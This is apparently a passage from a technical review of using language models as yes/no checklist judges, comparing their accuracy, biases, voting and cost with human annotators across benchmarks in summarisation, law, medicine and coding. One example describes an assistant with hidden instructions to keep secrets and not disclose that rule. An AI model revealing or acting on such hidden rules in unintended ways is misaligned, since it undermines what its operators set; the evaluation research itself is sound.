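Six ways of writing checklists and eight models make 48 combinations. Using checklists selectively brought a significant improvement in 20 of them on 885 pairs of answers, but in none of them on 250 single answers that people had rated from 1 to 5.

The count of 20 of 48 understates how well checklists did on pairs, because using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models. On single answers, though, the plainest generated checklist came last for half the models, behind even no checklist. No way of writing checklists was best for every model and task. Questions that named the expected content suited GPT-4o on both tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with them on single answers but with the TICK prompt on pairs.

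An improvement was also harder to detect on the single answers. There were fewer of them, and the experts' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones. The annotators of the pairs agreed more than 90% of the time. If people disagree about the right score, a real improvement in a model's judgement may not show up.

### Why the results differ

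A model's strength alone doesn't predict whether it will benefit from split questions. The weakest models gained the most from CheckEval, but the weaker models in the Apple test became less accurate.

One likely reason is that the studies compared split questions with overall judgements of different quality. Lee and colleagues limited *G-EVAL* to 20 tokens of output, too few for the model to reason before giving a rating. In the Apple test and in the work of Furuhashi and colleagues, the model reasoned in writing before it gave an overall judgement, which is harder to beat. This can't be the whole explanation, because SEEval also had the model reason and still trailed the checklists on average. But it is a good reason to distrust large gains over a prompt that requests only a rating, especially now that many models reason by default before they answer.

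Whether checklists help also depends on the quality being judged. On SummEval, they improved the correlation on coherence for all 12 models but lowered it on relevance for nine of them. Coherence breaks down fairly naturally into questions about order and connections between sentences. Relevance depends more on which facts in an article are important, and a summary can pass many small questions while leaving out the main point.

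In the Apple test, splitting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a model should refuse, because one question dealt directly with refusal, which the overall judgement had mixed up with general helpfulness. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell by about a quarter because the system also asked the safety questions there. Splitting also did poorly on code and formal reasoning, where checking an answer requires running the program or following the whole derivation.

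Evidence on who should write the questions is mixed. CheckEval's questions followed the definitions given to the human raters, and in law the requirements came from experts' answers. Shen and colleagues found that a list GPT-4o wrote from the instruction alone made the judge perform worse than it did with no list. Better questions also cannot make up for a weak judge. When Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef gave Qwen2-VL-7B questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best accuracy stayed at 66.3%.

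How well CheckEval seems to work can also depend on the measure used. Judged only by how much the 12 models agreed on the checklist answers, it did best on relevance, with a kappa of 0.76. But relevance was also the dimension where checklists most often lowered the correlation with human judgments.

Some of the mismatch comes from the questions themselves. When people filled in the checklists for 20 summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings. Even a checker that answered every question as those people did would not fully reproduce the ratings.

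### What a yes/no answer loses

A rating from 1 to 5 can separate a fair text from an excellent one, while a yes/no question puts both on the same side of a line. Choi and colleagues studied ratings with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the quality behind a score. In their model, the probability that a text gets a rating of at least k is:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

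Here θ is the quality of the text, βₖ is the threshold for rating k, and α is how sharply the rating responds to quality. A yes/no question has only one threshold. If that threshold is 0 and α is 2, texts of quality −0.5 and 0.5 get a "yes" 27% and 73% of the time, so the question separates them well. Texts of quality 2 and 3 get a "yes" 98% and 99.8% of the time, so the question barely separates them.

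Reducing quality to a yes/no answer loses information even when the checker makes no mistakes. If quality follows a bell curve and half the texts earn a "yes", those texts average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the rest average 0.80 below it. The answers therefore capture 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in quality. A scale with more levels captures more if its thresholds are optimally placed.

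The table sets these limits beside the reliability that Choi and colleagues measured on Topical-Chat. Reliability here is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts and not uncertainty in the estimate:

| Levels | Limit for one flawless rating | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.34–0.53 (understandability), 0.70–0.73 (groundedness) |
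| 3 | 0.81 | 0.57–0.87 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.81–0.97 |

Some measured values exceed the limit because Choi and colleagues combined ratings from four versions of each prompt. Reliability mostly rose with the number of levels, though going from five to seven brought no consistent gain. The low values for yes/no ratings are therefore weak evidence that models answer such questions badly. Choi and colleagues also did not test the same criterion on both a yes/no and a graded scale.

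Understandability falls well below the limit, perhaps because most chatbot replies are understandable. If the correct answer is "yes" for 95% of texts, even perfectly accurate answers capture only 22% of the variance.

A checklist can recover much of the detail about quality that a single yes/no answer loses. For a summary, an evaluator could ask whether it names the main event, gives the cause, and mentions the consequences. Four yes/no questions with well-spaced thresholds distinguish five levels of quality, as many as a five-point scale. But if each text passes all four or fails all four, the questions distinguish only two levels, and adding more that divide the texts the same way doesn't change this.

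CheckEval's results fit this pattern. Its advantage over *G-EVAL* was clearest among texts that people had rated highly. Among good summaries, CheckEval's correlation for fluency was 0.34 and *G-EVAL*'s was 0.16. Among poor texts, checklists did worse on fluency and on groundedness, which is whether a chatbot reply uses the fact it was given. Lee and colleagues found that poor replies often failed nearly every groundedness question, so their scores were all close to zero and the checklist couldn't rank them. For fluency, they suggest that the human raters cared more about general readability than about the strict grammar in the definition.

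The groundedness results also show that a question can be split into too many parts. The human raters had answered only yes or no on this dimension, so one question would have matched their task. Using 26 questions instead lowered the correlation for six of the 12 models, including the three largest open ones.

If the first half of a long report is clear and the second half is confused, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Is the report clear?" An evaluator can ask the question separately for each part, which keeps the answers binary and shows where the problem is. Jeong's checklists instead allow "partial", worth half a point. This captures some differences in degree, but the evaluator has to decide how to count a "partial" before calculating a TPR or TNR.

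## The checker compared with human annotators

An evaluator who wants to replace annotators with a checker needs to know how much money and time this would save, and whether the checker disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another.

### What people and models cost

Peng and colleagues report that labeling the 2,458 items in their benchmark took about 500 person-hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes per item. Lee and colleagues spent far less to run the CheckEval checklists on 1,600 news summaries, with model fees ranging from $1.30 for GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest model, to about $66 for GPT-4 Turbo.

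The tasks are too different for these figures to give a fair ratio. A news summary is a few sentences long, while the research reports in the benchmark averaged about 7,100 tokens and the coding sessions about 49,400. Providers charge by the token, so a checker would also cost much more on the coding sessions.

Comparisons within one task are more informative. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) had experts answer about 2,350 yes/no questions on 315 explanations, then used GPT-4o to check all 21,915 explanations their system had produced. At the same average number of answers per explanation, people would have had to give more than 160,000 answers to check them all.

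A model can also check more of each text than human annotators do. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) ran nine pilot rounds to find reliable annotators and paid them $2.70 for about seven minutes of work. The annotators checked one randomly chosen citation per explanation, while the model checked every citation.

However, answering the yes/no questions may be only a small part of the cost. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 yes/no requirements. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 of the questions for about $221, or 25 cents per answer per expert. At that rate, having one expert grade all 18 models' answers to every question would cost about $2,900. Writing the reference answers and checklists cost about $154,000, and using a checker doesn't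 reduce that cost.

### Agreement on explanations

The explanations in *iLLuMinaTE* were for students on online courses and covered why a model predicted that they would pass or fail. Four of the questions, such as whether the explanation used the predicted outcome correctly, applied to every explanation. The others depended on the theory of explanation that the prompt followed. One was whether the explanation selected the causes most relevant to the student.

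On 42 explanations, GPT-4o's answers matched the experts' 94.68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.71. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most answers are "yes" (about 92% in the larger set). If GPT-4o and the experts both said "yes" at that rate, they would agree 85% of the time by chance, and 94.68% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.64.

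Because agreement was high, Swamy and colleagues also used GPT-4o at a later stage, where a second prompt shortened the explanations for students. That stage had its own questions, and high agreement on one set doesn't guarantee it on another. Even within the first set, the experts' kappa fell to 0.52 on whether an explanation used the course's content and structure.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested the newer GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast on explanations of software failures. Twelve people with a background in software engineering judged 24 explanations on four requirements, and each model judged the same explanations. The table gives averages over the three models:

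| Requirement | Models' agreement with individual people | "Yes" answers from people | "Yes" answers from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 74.3% | 78.1% | 93.4% |
| Suggests concrete next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% | 90.3% |

The table does not support Porbeck, Adriano and Giese's conclusion that the models are a reliable proxy for people on everything except brevity. In every row, people said "yes" more often than the models agreed with them, so a checker that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people more often than the models did. Kappas calculated from each model's figures run from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the models agreed with people little more often than they would by chance.

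This is partly due to the choice of explanations. On each of the first three requirements, every one of the 24 explanations got a "yes" from at least half of the participants. (The average share of participants on the majority side equals the overall share of "yes" answers, which is possible only if "no" was never the majority answer.) The test therefore could not show whether a model would notice an explanation that most people thought had failed one of these requirements, because it included none.

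The explanations differed on brevity, but the human annotators did not agree unanimously on whether any of them was brief enough. They also rated brevity the hardest requirement to judge.

Porbeck and colleagues also tested the scores without relying on human opinion, by giving the explanations to a model that had to repair the bug. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs worked with the best-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the worst-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. Some of the gap between the best and worst quarters may come from the debugging material, such as code and error messages, which varied from trial to trial and could affect both the explanation and the repair. Still, this kind of test is useful wherever an explanation has a practical purpose.

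*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model replaces one member of a group of human raters or joins the group. Its dataset contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, each rated by five people on eight qualities, several of them with a yes or no. When GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B or Mixtral 8x22B replaced a randomly chosen person, agreement within the group stayed the same or rose on most qualities. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, lowered agreement on most.

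A model could fit in with the human annotators without being a good substitute for the whole group. GPT-4o's answers had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the majority's. Even with the best model for each quality, the correlation ranged from 0.93, for whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, to 0.54, for whether it contains unnecessary information.

Adding a model's votes to those of two people raised their correlation with the majority of all five people by about 0.02, to 0.83. Adding a third person instead raised it to 0.89. Adding a model to three or four people made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. Comparing a third person with a model favours the person, because that person's vote was part of the five-person majority and the model's was not.

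### Software design, law and medicine

Newer models come closer to matching human annotators on some specialist tasks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in real proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash check the agents' work against requirements from the experts who originally reviewed the proposals. On 852 items, two human reviewers agreed 89.6% of the time (kappa 0.75), and a single model answer matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74).

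Each of the three models answered every question three times. The majority of the nine answers agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% of the items and with the other on 89.7%. Where the reviewers agreed with each other, the majority answer matched theirs 95.8% of the time and differed on about 32 items.

Agreement was lower in law. In *LexRubric*, the checker Qwen3.6-27B gave the same answer as a legal expert 79.36% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589. When Chen, Li and colleagues used the answers to rank six models, the checker and the experts put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. Other model judges agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on about 99% of pairs, but that comparison covered 18 models, including several so weak that almost any judge would rank them at the bottom.

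The largest set of human labels comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with requirements written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that HealthBench's own checker, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% in both cases.

GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for finding met and unmet requirements. Always answering "met" would score about 0.44 on these data. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeats the test with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672 against other physicians who had labelled the same item.

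Two medical benchmarks from November 2026 include similar comparisons. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked answers about real laboratory reports. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and tested nine checkers on them.

| Source | Measure | People compared with people | Checker compared with people |
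|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Raw agreement | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| *MeditronFO*, on HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Balanced F1 | 0.756 | 0.795–0.851 |

The checker does at least as well as people in every row. But the kind of human answer it is compared with varies between rows, and this greatly affects the result.

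### How human disagreement limits the comparison

When two people give different answers to a yes/no question, a checker can match only one of them. If they agree on a share *a* of the questions, the checker's average agreement with the two can't exceed:

maximum average agreement = (1 + a) / 2

The limit is 94.8% for the reviewers in *SLR-Eval*. It is 87.8% for the physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, because they agreed on only 75.6% of items. Even a flawless checker would seem to make many mistakes if it were compared with each of those physicians separately.

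A checker agrees more often with the majority answer of several people than with one person's answer. Suppose that a checker and three people each answer 90% of questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. The checker then agrees with any one person on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. The majority answer is right about 97% of the time, so the checker agrees with it on about 88% of the questions.

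This explains much of the gap in the last row of the table. Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians with each other, but they compared the checkers with final labels, in which a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. If the final labels kept every answer that the two physicians shared, the physicians would match those labels 87.8% of the time on average. That is probably better than the best checker, whose balanced F1 was 0.851. This comparison favors the physicians, because the labels were based on their own answers. The annotators in the study by Peng and colleagues had the same advantage, and did about as well as the best models against labels they had helped to set.

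Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by judging the checker and the physicians against equally reliable standards. They compared the checker with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed. The checker scored slightly higher than the physicians overall but lower on detecting critical errors (0.906 against 0.930). The checker's interval for critical errors runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so the order could be different in another sample. The comparison is also limited to answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1,296 labels in all.

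Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 answers from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. Removing the answers of seven physicians with unusual habits lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the requirements also explained little of the disagreement.

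Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. An evaluator can therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but only a little, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Individual physicians differed little in strictness, but a consistently lenient checker inflates the share of "yes" answers, and grading more texts doesn't correct this. The models that judged software explanations tended to be lenient, answering "yes" far more often than people did to the questions about the causal chain and brevity.

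### What people still supply

People still need to decide what the checklist should require. For *SLR-Eval*, models drafted 1,709 requirements from the expert discussions, and researchers then revised, split, merged or removed 24% of them.

In *JHealthBench-L*, specialists accepted most of what GPT-5.5 drafted and rewrote only 4.4% of the requirements from scratch. The model was good at replacing foreign institutions and drug names. Physicians had to change some requirements' point values, split requirements that combined several conditions, and remove ones that made no clinical sense. More than a third of the problems they corrected were already in the original HealthBench. For example, one requirement deducted eight points for desirable first aid.

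For example, the machine-translated checklist for a conversation about chest pain required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers did. After physicians changed the requirement to the Japanese number, 48 of the same 54 answers met it. The checker may have made no mistakes with the translated version, so comparing its yes/no answers with human labels would not have exposed the problem.

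People also have to label a validation sample, and an old sample may not be enough when the checker changes. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma 4 31B is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on requirements written for a single conversation. The difference depends on the type of requirement, so subtracting a constant from Gemma's scores would not make them comparable with GPT-4.1's. The newest or largest model is not always the closest to human judgement. Of the nine checkers that Hisada and colleagues tested, the relatively small Qwen3.8-27B scored highest and GPT-6.1 Sol lowest.

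Disputed cases also need a human decision. The two reviewers in *SLR-Eval* disagreed on 89 items. The models' majority answer matched one reviewer on about 56 of these and the other on about 33, but this doesn't show which reviewer was right. Someone has to go back to the evidence or decide that the requirement is too vague to keep.

To save time, people can label only the items on which a checker's repeated answers differ, plus a random sample of the unanimous ones. The nine answers in *SLR-Eval* were unanimous on 85.8% of 39,698 items, which would leave about 5,600 for people to label, plus the sample. The sample is needed because unanimous answers can be wrong. In the study of software failures, Grok 4.1 Fast judged the brevity of each of 24 explanations 12 times. It gave the same answer every time for 22 of them, yet it agreed with people only 57.6% of the time.

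## Where the model answers a yes/no question wrongly

To find where checkers fail, researchers need reliable human labels and texts that even strong models misjudge. RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues' benchmark of research reports and coding sessions, provides both.

### Eighteen models on reports and coding sessions

Each of the 2,458 items in RuVerBench pairs one text with one requirement, and the checker answers whether the text meets it. The text is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding session, in which an AI agent works through a software task step by step, in the other 843. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the sessions 49,400. The human annotators followed written rules, such as accepting paraphrases and answering "yes" only when there was positive evidence, so an agent's plan to do something did not count as doing it.

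Peng and colleagues tested 18 models in the spring of 2026. They calculated balanced accuracy for four types of requirement and averaged the results. The table shows six of the models and the two groups of people who labelled the items:

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
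| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The two groups of people averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding sessions, so the best model matched them on reports and came within about a point on coding. But the two groups differed widely on coding, where GPT-5.4 was three points better than the internal annotators and five points worse than the hired ones. Both groups had an advantage because the final labels came from their own answers.

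Small gaps between models on coding sessions mean little, because only 145 of the 843 requirements are unmet. About 90 requirements concern planning, and if unmet requirements are as common there as elsewhere, about 15 of those are unmet. One more mistake on those 15 would lower a model's overall score by 0.8 points.

When checking reports, most models did best on requirements about format and worse on logic and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. When checking coding sessions, models did worst on requirements about tools and project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning but 72.1% on tool use, where the checker may have to inspect every relevant tool call in a very long record.

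### Partial fulfilment and added conditions

Peng and colleagues read the models' wrong answers alongside their justifications and found two main kinds of error. Sometimes a model accepts evidence for part of a requirement as if it covered the whole. Other times it adds a condition that the requirement doesn't contain.

In one example, condensed from a real session, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets such as access keys, and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, saying that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The checker was asked whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It answered "yes" because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the correct answer is "no" because the refusal revealed the rule.

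In another case, a table row had to include a study's title, a statistical test and a detail about industries. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row without them because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected an answer that described a filter for code copied from public sources. It did so because the answer never explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard, though the annotators had not required this.

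One error by DeepSeek V4 Pro fits neither description well. The agent had to write to the user in Chinese, but the model accepted English because the user had written in English. It applied a general rule of politeness instead of the stated requirement.

An evaluator may prevent some of these errors by asking about each required part of the table row separately, and by stating in the question that any wording is acceptable when only the meaning matters.

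Which way a model errs depends on the task as well as the model:

| Model | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Lenient: accepts partial reasoning and near matches | Strict: treats optional steps, or conditions that never arose, as required |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Lenient: accepts partial reasoning and near matches | Lenient: overlooks missing steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict about facts and formatting | Lenient: overlooks missing steps |

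These tendencies have exceptions. For example, GPT-5.4 was too lenient in one coding session, where the agent was supposed to merge similar tests but merged only some of them. An evaluator who needs a strict checker should therefore measure the model's true positive and true negative rates on their own task instead of relying on its reputation.

### Hard questions about short chats

Short texts can be difficult too. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 yes/no questions about chatbot replies. Four models first answered each whole checklist in one call, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. The models then answered those questions one at a time, and the questions on which they now agreed formed an easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The questions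 on which these two agreed formed the hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. Newer models varied widely on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The highest score was 84.8%, from o3, which had helped to set the labels.

These scores are a poor guide to how often a checker fails on ordinary chats, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose disputed questions. The labels are also less reliable than those in RuVerBench. When two people labelled 160 of the items, they agreed with the models' labels on only 85%. If the people were right, a flawless checker would be marked wrong on about 15% of the items.

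Scores also depend on which model does the checking. When models answered a whole checklist at once without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4o's answers gave one model's replies a score of 80% of requirements met, while GPT-5.1's gave 55%. When three checkers reasoned about one question at a time, their scores were between 62% and 74%.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Several studies report that models tend to answer "yes" when they check other work. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. The three best models made 60 to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

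Newer models have a similar problem when they validate test items. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of models chose the acceptable sentence in pairs from BLiMP, a set of grammar tests. People's judgements did not support the official answer for 5.5% of the pairs. The panel matched people's verdicts on about 95% of the pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones, because it nearly always chose the official answer.

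Survey-style questions can make models lean towards "no". People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, but *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more negative answers in yes/no formats than on continuous scales. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". A correction that suits one model could therefore make another worse.

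A model can also answer "yes" because of the question's format. It may be biased towards the word "yes" or towards the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these biases from the model's judgement by varying each factor independently. An evaluator could similarly ask whether a summary names the cause of an accident, then whether it omits the cause. If the model answers "yes" to both, the evaluator can tell that one answer is wrong without needing human labels.

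### Negated requirements

Reversing a question can itself cause errors, because models can misread negation. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 requirements for counselling conversations in several forms. One pair expressed the same requirement positively and with a negation. Another pair expressed it with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and with an exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). Six low-cost models judged 60 translated conversations and 144 constructed cases against Korean and English versions of the requirements.

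The models changed their verdict between equivalent wordings in 11 to 12% of cases with English requirements and 14 to 15% with Korean ones. When two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, so at a rate of 12%, at least 6% of the individual verdicts are wrong. This assumes that the two wordings are equivalent, but Claude drafted them and no person reviewed them before the experiment.

In one case, a counsellor ended with a summary, as required. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly when the requirement, written in Korean, was phrased positively. When the requirement instead said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", the model found the summary but applied the rule backwards, reporting a violation on the grounds that the counsellor *did* summarise.

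On the constructed cases with Korean requirements, the share of verdicts that changed between equivalent wordings ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, changed its verdict between the positive and negated forms in 3.5% of these cases and between the condition and exception forms in none. With English requirements, its rates were 0% and 2.2%, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 also reasoned before answering, while the six low-cost models did little or no reasoning, so its strength may not be the only reason for its low rates.

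Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, did far worse in a related test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical requirements and checked whether the model reversed its answers. The model did so for only 16.8% of the replies written by one model and 32.2% of those by another. When they reversed the reply instead, the answer changed as expected in 37.7% of cases. Another small model had written the reversed versions, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, the results justify testing a small checker on a few reversed questions before using it.

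### Several questions in one call

A checker costs less to run if it answers several questions each time it reads a text, but it can also become less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of their benchmark. On research reports, asking four questions per call instead of one changed balanced accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding sessions, asking four or five questions per call made all six models less accurate, and five of them lost between 15 and 35 points.

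The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The coding sample contains only about 18 planning requirements, of which perhaps three are unmet, so one changed answer can move the overall score by about four points. Some losses are also so large that divided attention isn't an obvious explanation. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full set of coding items, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than chance. Badly formatted output may have contributed, because Peng and colleagues replaced answers that their program couldn't read with random ones. Even so, the losses are large and consistent enough that asking one question per call is safer for long sessions.

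Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in their pilot test for CheckEval, but that test used much easier material. Its texts were short summaries and chatbot replies, and each call contained related questions. A model checking the spelling and grammar of three sentences can answer every question from the same few lines. In a coding session, the evidence for one question may be thousands of tokens away from the evidence for the next.

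But length can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues also found a large difference on chats. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it answered one question at a time and 70.4% when it answered the whole checklist, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Their selection method probably exaggerates the difference, because they kept questions that had caused disagreement when models read whole checklists and based the labels on answers to single questions.

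Asking all the questions at once may also save less money than expected. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models answer checklist questions one at a time and all together, on texts such as essays and chatbot replies. Asking them together cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

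### Stricter prompts and written reasons

Peng and colleagues also tested a prompt that allowed a "yes" only if the text met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the two weakest of the six models, but fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6, the strongest. On reports, the changes ranged from −4.0 to +1.0 points.

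A strict prompt can stop a checker from accepting partial fulfilment, but it can also lead it to add conditions. This prompt told models to answer "no" when the evidence was implicit, whereas the human annotators had accepted clear paraphrases. A prompt to accept equivalent wording also had mixed results, from −8.1 to +2.4 points across the two kinds of text.

Asking for reasons before the verdict is a more dependable improvement for models that don't already reason. In RubricEval, it added 6.7 to 9.0 points whether the models answered questions one at a time or together. Han and Kim found that it also made different models agree more. But a model can still give a correct reason and return the wrong verdict, as in the counselling example.

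### Voting

Another remedy is to ask the same checker the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is correct with probability p and the answers are independent, the majority of k votes, with k odd, is correct with probability:

P = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are correct. If p is 0.8, the majority is correct 90% of the time with three votes, 94% with five and 98% with nine. If p is 0.4, the figures are 35%, 32% and 27%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the checker usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong.

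Peng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Five votes improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points on reports and 4.3 on coding sessions, and further votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding sessions with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. The model answered wrongly more often than rightly on about a fifth of the requirements, where extra votes only reinforced the wrong answer.

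Voting over repeated runs corrects little when the checker is already very consistent. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's answers agreed on 97.2% of requirements over eight runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changes verdicts more than repeating it does. Voting on answers to a single wording can't remove an error that the wording causes.

Majority voting is also the wrong rule for models that accept almost everything. Suppose that five models each have a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to the limits reported in *Beyond Consensus*, and that their errors are independent. The majority would reject only 10% of unmet requirements, compared with 25% for one model alone. If a single "no" were enough to reject, the panel would reject 76% of unmet requirements and still accept 82% of met ones. *Beyond Consensus* found that a similar rule, called a "minority veto", works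 better than a majority but is still limited by the low TNR of the individual models.

### Do different checkers make the same mistakes?

A second model can correct a checker's mistakes only where it doesn't make the same ones. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. They concluded that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the requirement is.

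Rao and Callison-Burch reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On the questions Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. The figure for the Decider was 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%.

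Much of the difference comes from which errors each study examined. Peng and colleagues compared all the mistakes of three models. From each of seven collections, Rao and Callison-Burch took only the 12 errors that a decision model was most confident about. Those are the cases where a text is most likely to mislead every reader in the same way.

The questions also differed. RuVerBench uses yes/no requirements, and people settled its labels by going back to the evidence. The seven collections mostly use graded scales, on which the language models and Jev tended to give lower ratings than people did. If all the models follow a stricter convention than the human raters, they will be marked wrong on the same items. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them, so some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels.

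Even the RuVerBench models' overlap of 16 to 21% is an estimated three to four times what chance would produce. If the three models' errors were independent, their balanced accuracies would imply an overlap of roughly 4% on reports and 7% on coding sessions. This estimate assumes that overlap means the items two models both got wrong, as a share of those at least one got wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch's closest comparison is on HealthBench, which has yes/no requirements. There, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected by chance. Different checkers therefore make some of the same mistakes on yes/no questions, but far fewer than one would expect from the 96%.

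Models from the same family are a poor choice for a panel because their votes tend to be correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 between those of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, even panels that combined a decision model with language models from three companies were not significantly more accurate than their best member.

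### A second model that checks explanations

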